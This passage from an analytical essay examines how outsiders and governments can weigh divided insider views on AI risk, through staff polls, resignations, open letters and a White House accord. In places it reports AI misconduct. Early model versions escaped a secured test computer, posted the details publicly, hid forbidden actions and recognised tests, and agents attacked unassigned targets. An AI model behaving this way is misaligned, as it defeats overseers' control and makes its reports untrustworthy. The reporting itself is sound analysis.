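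A few senior people also decide what to conclude from all this evidence. For Opus 4.6, one group of teams wrote an assessment, a separate team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. The verdict that Mythos Preview could not replace researchers was mainly the officer's judgment, based on talking with staff and watching their work. Anthropic considered this judgment well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to show to others. An outsider who defers to the verdict is therefore relying mainly on one person's interpretation of what many colleagues said and did.

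Staff can work closely with a model without understanding it. Early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules while Anthropic was using them internally. A tester asked one version to escape a secured test computer, and it did, but it also posted details of the escape on public websites. In rare cases, early versions took actions they seemed to know were forbidden and tried to hide them. Anthropic writes that it did not know the risk was this high when it first gave these versions to its staff, because its automated checks could not easily imitate long working sessions on connected computers. Staff polled that week would probably have been too optimistic, despite having full access.

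Models also now help produce some of the evidence about themselves. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, praised the company for publishing so much detail but objected that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". His point also applies to the polls, because if employees rely on the same software to see what a model can do, a fault in it could mislead all of them.

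### Decisions that did not need agreement

Anthropic has sometimes avoided settling these disagreements. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but called this a "gray zone" and published the kind of sabotage risk report its policy would have required if the model had crossed it. The two employees who thought Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior researcher and the 11 who thought it could not do so within three months could all have supported that decision.

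Anthropic did much the same with weapons. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treats the model as if it could and applies the matching protections, such as automatic filters and controls on who is exempt from them.

Clear test results produce agreement. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in one hacking set on all ten attempts. External testers found that it was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They also found that it could not break into a simulated industrial control system or find a new way out of a properly secured test computer. Anthropic decided to give access only to selected partners, who would use the model to find and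 fix weaknesses in their own systems. The company and the testers did not disagree about anything that mattered to this decision.

Anthropic's staff and an external group also separately described the same weaknesses in Mythos Preview. The staff complained of poor taste, poor verification and weak judgment of evidence. The external group gave the model an unpublished research problem and reported that it found four of the five insights needed, but could not tell which of its ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The two groups found these faults in different tasks, so outsiders have good reason to believe the reports.

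Published decisions can make a lab look more united than it is. Anthropic's cards, for example, do not record who argued against a release or how close the decision was.

### Agreement about now and about three months from now

In the staff polls, 14 of 16 people agreed that Opus 4.6 was not yet a replacement for a junior researcher, and 17 of 18 said the same of Mythos Preview. When the question extended to the next three months, agreement fell to 11 of 16 and 13 of 18.

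Some of that increase is unavoidable, because anyone who thinks a model can do the job now must also think it will be able to in three months. But most of the dissenters disagreed about the near future, even though the poll asked only about improvements to the tools around an existing model. Forecasts about superintelligence leave far more room for disagreement.

METR also limited its agreement in this way. Its review covered Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models, and it stated that the conclusion did not apply to Mythos Preview. Hubinger similarly considers the risk from today's models low but worries about later ones.

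Forecasts about the next models have also been hard to check. In February Anthropic expected with high probability that models in the near future could cross its threshold for AI research. In July it decided that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold, but by then the threshold had changed. A model that could replace every entry-level researcher might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, which requires a model to be able to replace the company's entire research staff. Readers therefore can't tell from the July decision whether the February forecast was wrong.

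Agreement about present models may not last. Anthropic described its verdict on Opus 4.6 as more tenuous than its verdict on any earlier model, and it was even less confident in its verdict on Mythos Preview. As models pass the tests that used to settle the question, insiders have to rely more on impressions, which differ from person to person.

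## Resignations, open letters and the insiders who stay

Anthropic's polls cover only people who still work there. Insiders who resign in public usually explain why they left, and they can criticise the company without risking their jobs. Their explanations mix claims about danger with claims about the company's conduct. A claim about danger, such as that AI could kill everyone within a decade, is a forecast, and resigning does not make anyone better at forecasting. Employees may, however, have seen the company's conduct directly. People on a safety team, for example, can say whether the team received the computing power that managers had promised.

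### Who left and what they said

Anthropic began with such a departure, when its founders left OpenAI. One of them, Benjamin Mann, later said that safety had not seemed to be the priority there when it mattered, according to *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador. The newspaper counts Coxon's as the twelfth public departure of this kind from the two companies. The table leaves out Anthropic's founders and adds three researchers who left Google DeepMind.

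| Left | Person | Lab and role | Stated concern | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI, safety researcher | Even builders who trust their ship need lifeboats | Conduct |
| By 17 April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | Leaders would not act responsibly around the arrival of AGI | Conduct |
| 14 May 2024 | Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI, policy researcher | Transparency | Conduct |
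| 16 May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-head of the Superalignment team | Safety came second to products | Conduct |
| 31 May 2024 | Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI, safety researcher | Much less trust in the company's mission | Conduct |
| 5 June 2024 | Todor Markov | OpenAI, researcher | The founding charter could become a smokescreen | Conduct |
| 15 November 2024 | Richard Ngo | OpenAI, alignment researcher | Hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world | Conduct |
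| 29 November 2024 | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, policy researcher | Unease about internal changes | Conduct |
| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of Safeguards Research | A world in peril, and pressure to set aside what matters most | Both |
| 7 March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, hardware and robotics | Surveillance and lethal autonomy under a Pentagon contract | Conduct |
| June 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, alignment researcher | Safeguards may not be enough | Danger |
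| August 2026 | Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, safety researcher | Chance of immense harm within five years | Danger |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining researcher | A race to superintelligence | Both |
| Announced 14 September 2026 | Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, safety researcher | AI could kill everyone | Danger |

The people who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly questioned whether the company deserved trust. In 2026, everyone in the table except Kalinowski warned about the danger of AI itself. Outsiders can learn different things from the two sets of statements, though news stories often present them as one series of warnings.

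Leike's complaint was the easiest to check. His team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and in July 2023 OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. When he left, he wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI disbanded the team the month Leike left.

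In his reply, Altman neither conceded nor disputed Leike's point about computing power. An outsider who knew nothing about alignment research could reasonably conclude that Leike's account was broadly accurate.

Kokotajlo's reason for resigning was a prediction about how his bosses would behave. He had worked under them, which gives it some weight, but nobody can check it until AGI arrives. Sharma gave no examples of the pressures he mentioned, and he left to write and study poetry, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*. Outsiders learn little from his letter except that the head of a safeguards team was unhappy enough to leave.

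### What Coxon witnessed and what he predicted

Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on his interview with the Wall Street Journal. Having worked at both labs, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but were locked in a race.

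He also told the Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. So his charge that "neither company is acting responsibly" is not based on any misconduct he witnessed at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, likewise interprets him as believing that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure around it.

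The charge is mainly an inference about how companies behave under competition. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios. He may well be right, but the argument is about competition, so outsiders can assess it almost as well as he can. An economist who has studied other industries may judge it better than someone who trains models.

Coxon's direct observations are more useful. He said models regularly recognise when someone is testing them and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. He also said colleagues use "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the period leading up to self-improving models.

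Coxon's best-known observation was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marks and Hubinger broadly confirmed this, as did Turner, who had worked at a third lab. According to NDTV's *Jacob's Right*, Turner wrote that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that preventing this had been his day job. Turner's "many researchers" is safer than Coxon's "the people building AI", which is too sweeping because several people from the labs don't share the belief, including the former OpenAI colleague who told the BBC that Coxon was exaggerating.

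Coxon forecast that the labs were on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a scientist known for criticizing AI companies' claims, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon. But Talking Points Memo quotes Marcus calling the posts a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on how people at the two labs think. An outsider can likewise believe what Coxon says about his colleagues without accepting his timeline.

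Marcus also objects that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. This is a serious objection to deference, because someone who trains models may know how well the models write code, but whether a rogue system could spread a pathogen or keep control of a power grid is partly a question for epidemiologists and grid engineers, few of whom work on pretraining.

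Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News. Two days later, Anthropic and Altman still had not answered him directly, Mint reported. But that week Altman told OpenAI's staff the company would consider slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other labs.

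### Several warnings in one week

Other former insiders spoke up within days. On 10 September, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind said AI companies should be more open about the risks, according to Mint. Engels followed on 12 September. He had left DeepMind's safety team three weeks earlier to join METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *‘We need more time’* in The Indian Express. He said he did not know the exact probability of immense harm, but he called it "terrifying" and wanted AI development to slow down so that alignment research could keep up.

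Two days after Engels, Chughtai warned that time could be running out to prevent the worst, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he was still optimistic that people could develop AI safely and had joined BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety. Google did not immediately comment. Turner spoke again in October, putting the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three and urging companies to slow their largest training runs, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

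Turner had left in June and Engels in August, though so many warnings in one week made it look like an exodus. Coxon, Engels and Chughtai had all signed the July letter on pacing AI development while they were still employed. The main change in September was that millions of people were now listening. An outsider who had already counted the July signatures should not count the same people again as new evidence of worry.

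Misattribution can also easily lead readers to count one opinion twice. The Indian Express attributed Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% to Coxon. A reader who saw both that article and Hubinger's own post would think that two insiders had reached the same figure.

### Contracts that bought silence

Before May 2024, the silence of most former OpenAI employees was weak evidence that they were content. The company asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The terms also barred those who signed from revealing that the promise existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign so that he could keep his right to criticise the company, though he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

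Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms the day after Leike left. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The company released former employees from the promise and said it would not take their vested equity. Documents settled this dispute within about a week, much faster than any evidence could settle a dispute about extinction.

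On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know things about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that they have little obligation to share, and that employees are therefore among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary laws protecting whistleblowers did not help much, they added, because those laws mainly cover illegal acts and few rules applied to AI. They asked companies to commit to four things:

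- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

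OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

The letter is an argument, made by people who had access, against full deference. If insiders can't say what they know, outsiders end up deferring to whatever the company allows them to hear. The signatures also showed how hard it was to speak. Five of the 13 signers still worked at a frontier lab, and only one of those five, Neel Nanda, signed by name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

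### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of July 2026, had a very different reception inside the companies. Amodei, Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta AI and other senior managers signed it. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories wrote that industry, government and society may need the option to gain time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and that competition makes it hard for any company to do this alone.

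A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Reliable staff totals exist only for the publicly traded companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024 and Meta about 74,000, so roughly one employee in 1,000 signed at each. These rates are nearly meaningless because most of the other employees have nothing to do with frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies in July 2026, and estimates of their size went out of date quickly. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees, 18% signed, and if it had 6,000, 9% did. The two companies' rates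 would be similar only if Anthropic were at least 1.6 times the size of OpenAI. Press estimates usually showed OpenAI as the larger company, so Anthropic's staff were probably much more likely to sign.

That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic's staff had seen more alarming evidence. Their chief executive signed, so they had little to fear from signing too. Worried people had also been moving there from OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he resigned, and the list shows a William Saunders and a Todor Markov there as well. When worried people gather at one company, its staff can hold different opinions from a rival's even if both see similar models.

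A signature isn't proof of access either. The signatories include recruiters, account executives and a content producer. Nor do they all think that catastrophe is likely. Seventy of them left public comments, and the comments disagree about nearly everything except the value of having the option to slow down:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think that the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Nate Kratzer of Meta thought that good outcomes were the most likely but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.
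- Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building AI smarter than humans, without knowing how to control it, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".
- Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was adding to the race and making catastrophe much more likely.

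The letter therefore shows agreement on a policy among people whose risk estimates probably differ a great deal. It is still good evidence for a government that wants to know whether industry insiders would support such tools. Critics misread the letter when they count all 1,134 signatories as people who expect doom, or when they take its moderate wording as proof that the signatories are calm.

### Why worried people stay

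Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon was more unusual than Coxon's resignation. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had often resigned with warnings, but this time people who were staying confirmed some of the claims. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead.

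Someone can therefore stay without thinking the danger is small. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 20% has a reason to stay if she believes her work reduces it a little and resigning would change nothing. A colleague who puts it at 2% has a reason to leave if he thinks the company mainly uses his work to reassure the public. Nanda, who says he would leave DeepMind if he didn't think his work reduced the risk, reasons like the first researcher. Staying has not stopped him from signing both letters.

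Outsiders can't infer a person's risk estimate from their decision to stay or leave. That decision depends on what the person thinks the job accomplishes, what another job would accomplish and what rivals would do. It also depends on money and on whether the person likes their colleagues.

Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, and Coxon, who worked on pretraining there, both signed the July letter. Joseph commented that models were doing more of the team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had significantly increased the rate of progress. He thought it prudent to have the ability to slow down. Although both men saw similar work and wanted a way to slow it, Joseph stayed to lead it while Coxon left the industry.

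The weakness in the reasoning of those who stay is that if every lab continues because it thinks the others are less careful, together they can produce the race they fear, even if each is sincere. Coxon saw this from the inside and concluded that private companies should not be the ones to decide whether to continue.

### Shares, sacrifice and the charge of marketing

Economists call a signal costly when it is expensive to fake. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares there only start to vest after six, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Mills observes that earlier resigners had mostly stayed for years and presumably kept their vested shares.

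Financial interest is a weak explanation for Coxon's warning. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he might profit if talk of godlike AI raised the value of the whole industry. But he accused OpenAI too, and he said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Such a ban would hurt every lab's share price.

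Giving up money shows that people believe what they say, though they may still be wrong. It is strong evidence when the main question is whether someone is honest, as when she reports that her team did not get the computers it was promised. But someone who predicts that a superintelligence will kill everyone can be honest and still not know. Coxon's sacrifice therefore makes his account of his colleagues' fears more credible but adds very little support for his timeline.

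There is some basis for suspecting that these warnings are marketing. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and OpenAI reportedly wants more than $1 trillion in its own listing, according to Nolan. A warning that a product might take over the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may hear only that, even if the speaker is sincere.

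It is much less plausible that the companies organised the resignations. Employees who quit, give up shares and accuse their employer of gambling with people's lives are bad publicity, and Anthropic didn't publicise Coxon's post. The charge is stronger against executives, whose companies might gain from rules that burden smaller rivals more. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the July letter but called his endorsement conflicted, because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage.

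Insiders can also have financial reasons to keep quiet. Someone who expects shares to vest next year has a reason to wait before speaking out. A former employee who holds shares in a private company can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, so she has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Even people who are free to criticise usually can't disclose confidential information, so a warning may reach the public without the evidence behind it. Someone with nothing specific to report might give a vague warning like Sharma's, but so might someone who isn't allowed to share the details.

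### How few resignations can fit wide or rare worry

Suppose four of a lab's 4,000 employees resign in one year and publicly warn about safety. That could happen at two very different workplaces.

Two hypothetical AI companies each have 4,000 staff. In the first, half the staff (2,000 people) are privately alarmed, but each has only a 0.2% chance of resigning publicly in a given year, because they have shares to lose or think they do more good inside. That gives an average of four public resignations a year. In the second, only 5% of the staff (200 people) are alarmed, but each has a 2% chance of resigning publicly, because they are more independent or have other jobs waiting, so the average is also four.

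An outsider who sees four resignations among 4,000 people can't tell whether few people were alarmed or many were alarmed and most of them stayed. A critic who calls the four a tiny minority is assuming that alarmed people usually resign, while an activist who calls them the tip of an iceberg is assuming that they seldom do.

Signing an open letter requires less sacrifice than resigning, so letters should reveal more about what insiders believe, but only if outsiders know how strong a commitment a signature represents. Suppose two workplaces each have 4,000 employees, of whom 2,000 are alarmed at the first and 200 at the second, and 60% of alarmed employees would sign a given letter. If the letter is so strongly worded that only 3% of the others would sign, it would get 1,260 signatures at the first workplace and 234 at the second. But if it is so mild that 30% of the others would sign, it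 would get 1,260 at the second workplace too.

*Pacing the Frontier* is a fairly mild letter that chief executives were willing to sign, so the number of signatures can't show how many insiders are alarmed. An anonymous survey of all staff with a precise question could show this, and any lab could run one in a week.

### What the dissent undercuts

Public dissent weakens trust in some official statements much more than in others. Coxon did not dispute Anthropic's assessment that its present models pose low risk, and Hubinger repeated that assessment. A reader who trusted the company's report on its existing models has little reason to stop trusting it because Coxon resigned.

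OpenAI's assurances lost more credibility in 2024. The company had publicly promised computing power to Leike's team, but Leike reported that it had not given the team reliable access to the resources it needed. Anyone who had taken that promise as evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety should have trusted its later promises less. The exit papers further damaged the company's credibility because they showed that it had suppressed the kind of testimony that might have exposed a problem.

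The resignations give less reason to distrust insiders as a group. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Turner all think the danger is real, so Coxon's quarrel with Hubinger is poor evidence that insiders can't agree about it.

Some dissent is unrelated to the risk of catastrophe. Kalinowski resigned because she thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. Citizens can form a view on that without seeing an unreleased model.

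The people best placed to report misconduct often have the most to lose by reporting it. In an essay published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei proposed giving independent auditors the same access to frontier models as employees. An auditor with no shares in the company could contradict it without giving up a fortune. But auditors would also need the right to publish, which METR did not have when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6.

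## How governments receive and use divided insider advice

Amodei's proposal for independent auditors was the first step in a plan to slow AI development, and most of that plan depended on governments. Within a week, the heads of the largest AI companies had publicly taken opposite sides on it, and President Trump had rejected it.

### The dispute over pace

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but he worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to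 take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei wants independent auditors to work inside each lab, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, but he does not want to halt training. Under his proposal, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

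His own advice had changed quickly. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compares studying them to psychology experiments on bacteria. Earlier in 2026 he still called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By the autumn he was arguing for a slower pace, so a government that had adopted his earlier view on his authority would have been following advice he no longer gave. He attributes the change to new evidence, some of it public, so officials can ask whether that evidence justifies it.

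*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. The leaders of the other three labs were replying to Amodei's essay, so the four judgments were not independent. They weren't simply repeating him, though, since Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had proposed in July a body that could coordinate a slowdown.

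Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected the positions of the main company leaders for the Associated Press.

| Leader | Coordinated slowdown | Who should check that models are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Outside evaluators inside each lab, backed by law |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes, but progress would stay rapid | Outside evaluators and mandatory national rules |
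| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes, with details to work out | A standards body, probably funded by the industry |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | Competitors, who would review each model before release |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes deliberate pacing | Outside evaluators, with many countries and academics involved |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | Each lab, driven by competition and legal liability |
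| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No | Each company, under existing law and market pressure |

Musk makes the most direct case for deferring to insiders. He thinks a government official without deep technical knowledge would have difficulty telling whether a model is ready for release, whereas competitors could find its faults in a week or two and would have a reason to report them. But competitors would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, and if they all train models in similar ways, they could miss the same faults.

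Huang and Zuckerberg accept that AI needs safeguards. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and that Huang says companies should run as fast as they can but stop when something is out of control. Zuckerberg believes that customers will avoid agents they cannot trust and that careless labs will be held liable, so he disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether companies acting alone have enough reason to be careful.

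Suppose another month of testing would cost a lab $200 million in sales and prevent an expected $500 million of harm. If the lab would have to pay for all that harm, it gains by testing. If it would have to pay for only $100 million of it, perhaps because victims could not trace the damage to its model, it gains by releasing. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore strong for faults that customers notice but weak for harm to strangers, and it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to sue the lab.

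The leaders' motives are also in dispute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A coordinated slowdown could help preserve its lead. That would not explain Musk's support, since his lab is behind. Karpf also agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but concludes from this that Amodei should have less power over the pace. Karpf thus defers only partly, giving weight to an insider's warning but rejecting his authority to choose the remedy.

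### From seven positions to one policy

Four leaders of frontier labs had just asked for a slower pace when Trump phoned Huang live on stage at a conference on 14 September and said that the United States would not allow anyone to slow the race. Huang agreed, according to Al Bayan's *رهان المليارات.. زوكربيرغ وهوانغ يرفضان فرملة الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Trump thus sided with Huang and Zuckerberg, of whom only Zuckerberg runs a frontier lab.

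On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed, along with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nadella attended but did not sign, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Each company committed to four things:

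- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

People who disagreed about pace could all sign the accord because none of its four commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models. Zuckerberg had already accepted outside evaluators. The accord also makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), which is close to what he had argued two weeks earlier. Amodei got outside checks, though without the employee-like access he had asked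 for. An official could accurately say that the industry agrees with the White House about audits, but not that it agrees about pace.

The accord is voluntary and has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If courts judged reasonable conduct by the accord, a lab without an auditor might find it harder to defend itself after an accident, and Zuckerberg's argument for relying on liability would be somewhat more convincing.

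On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world in AI, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports. A group with that task may still listen to worried insiders, but it will probably ask first whether following their advice would mean losing that lead.

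In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI and to pace the frontier more generally. He wants companies to remain liable for harm. The White House instead continued with the accord. Its signatories met with administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

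### What other states would be trusting

Other governments can easily mistake the official American position for the view of American experts. In September 2026 that position was much closer to Zuckerberg's than to the view of the other lab leaders. A state that defers to Washington therefore also relies on Washington's choice of which insiders to side with.

Suppose a foreign ministry thinks there is an 80% chance that one of two camps of American insiders is right, and a 60% chance, if so, that Washington backs the right one. The chance that Washington's position is correct is then 48%. If the ministry can follow the public dispute and choose equally well, it gains nothing by letting Washington choose. It would have a reason to defer only if American officials had seen evidence that helped them choose better and were using it. Trump's stated reason, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry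 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that "whoever wins AI wins", and that is a reason to go fast whether the risk is 1% or 25%.

The December meeting gave other states an example of receiving a conclusion without the evidence. According to Reuters, the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies about the security of cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks outside the United States depend on encryption too. There may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, since details of a weakness could help attackers, but a foreign central bank would still have to decide whether to spend money on replacing its systems. The accord's auditors would not help it either, because they report to a committee of the company's own board.

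Washington can also prevent foreign governments, including allies, from testing frontier models themselves by barring their citizens from using them. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

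Some insiders who warn about AI's dangers also advise governments on which countries should have the technology. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. A government could accept Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack, which he is well placed to interpret, and still reject his view of which countries should lead.

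### How advisory bodies describe division

Governments also get advice from international panels. The broadest on AI safety produces the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write. According to the 2026 edition, AI progress through 2030 could slow or level off, continue at about its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. The first edition, in 2025, reported that some experts thought a loss of human control implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

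In September 2026 Bengio and Hinton also published a paper with Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. A joint paper contains what all its authors were willing to sign, so it gives governments good evidence of common ground among academics and rival labs, but readers cannot tell from it how much the authors disagree about everything else.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals, and their job is to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. They are a broader group than any lab's staff, but few if any of them can see what a lab's staff see, so the panel can compare insiders' public claims more easily than it can check them.

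The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked on the same problem for decades and reports disagreement more systematically than the AI report does. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. A separate scale defines words about probability, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The AI report mostly uses ordinary words such as "plausible" and "some experts", which have no fixed meaning.

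On the climate panel's scale, the claim that current AI systems cannot escape human control would probably get fairly high confidence, since testers have examined those systems and most insiders agree. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone would get very low confidence, because the evidence is limited and agreement is low. Very low confidence means that nobody should rely much on any particular probability, not that the probability is low. Governments often miss this distinction, and insiders do not help when they state a probability such as 10% without saying how confident they are in it.

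The climate panel sometimes declines to give a single number. In 2013 it put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at a likely 1.5–4.5°C and gave no best estimate, because different lines of evidence disagreed. In 2021, with better evidence, it gave a best estimate of 3°C. It also reports possibilities outside its likely range. For a future with very high emissions, its likely range for sea level rise by 2100 is 0.63–1.01 metres, but it adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough. An engineer who received only the middle figure of 0.77 metres might build a sea wall that was far too low.

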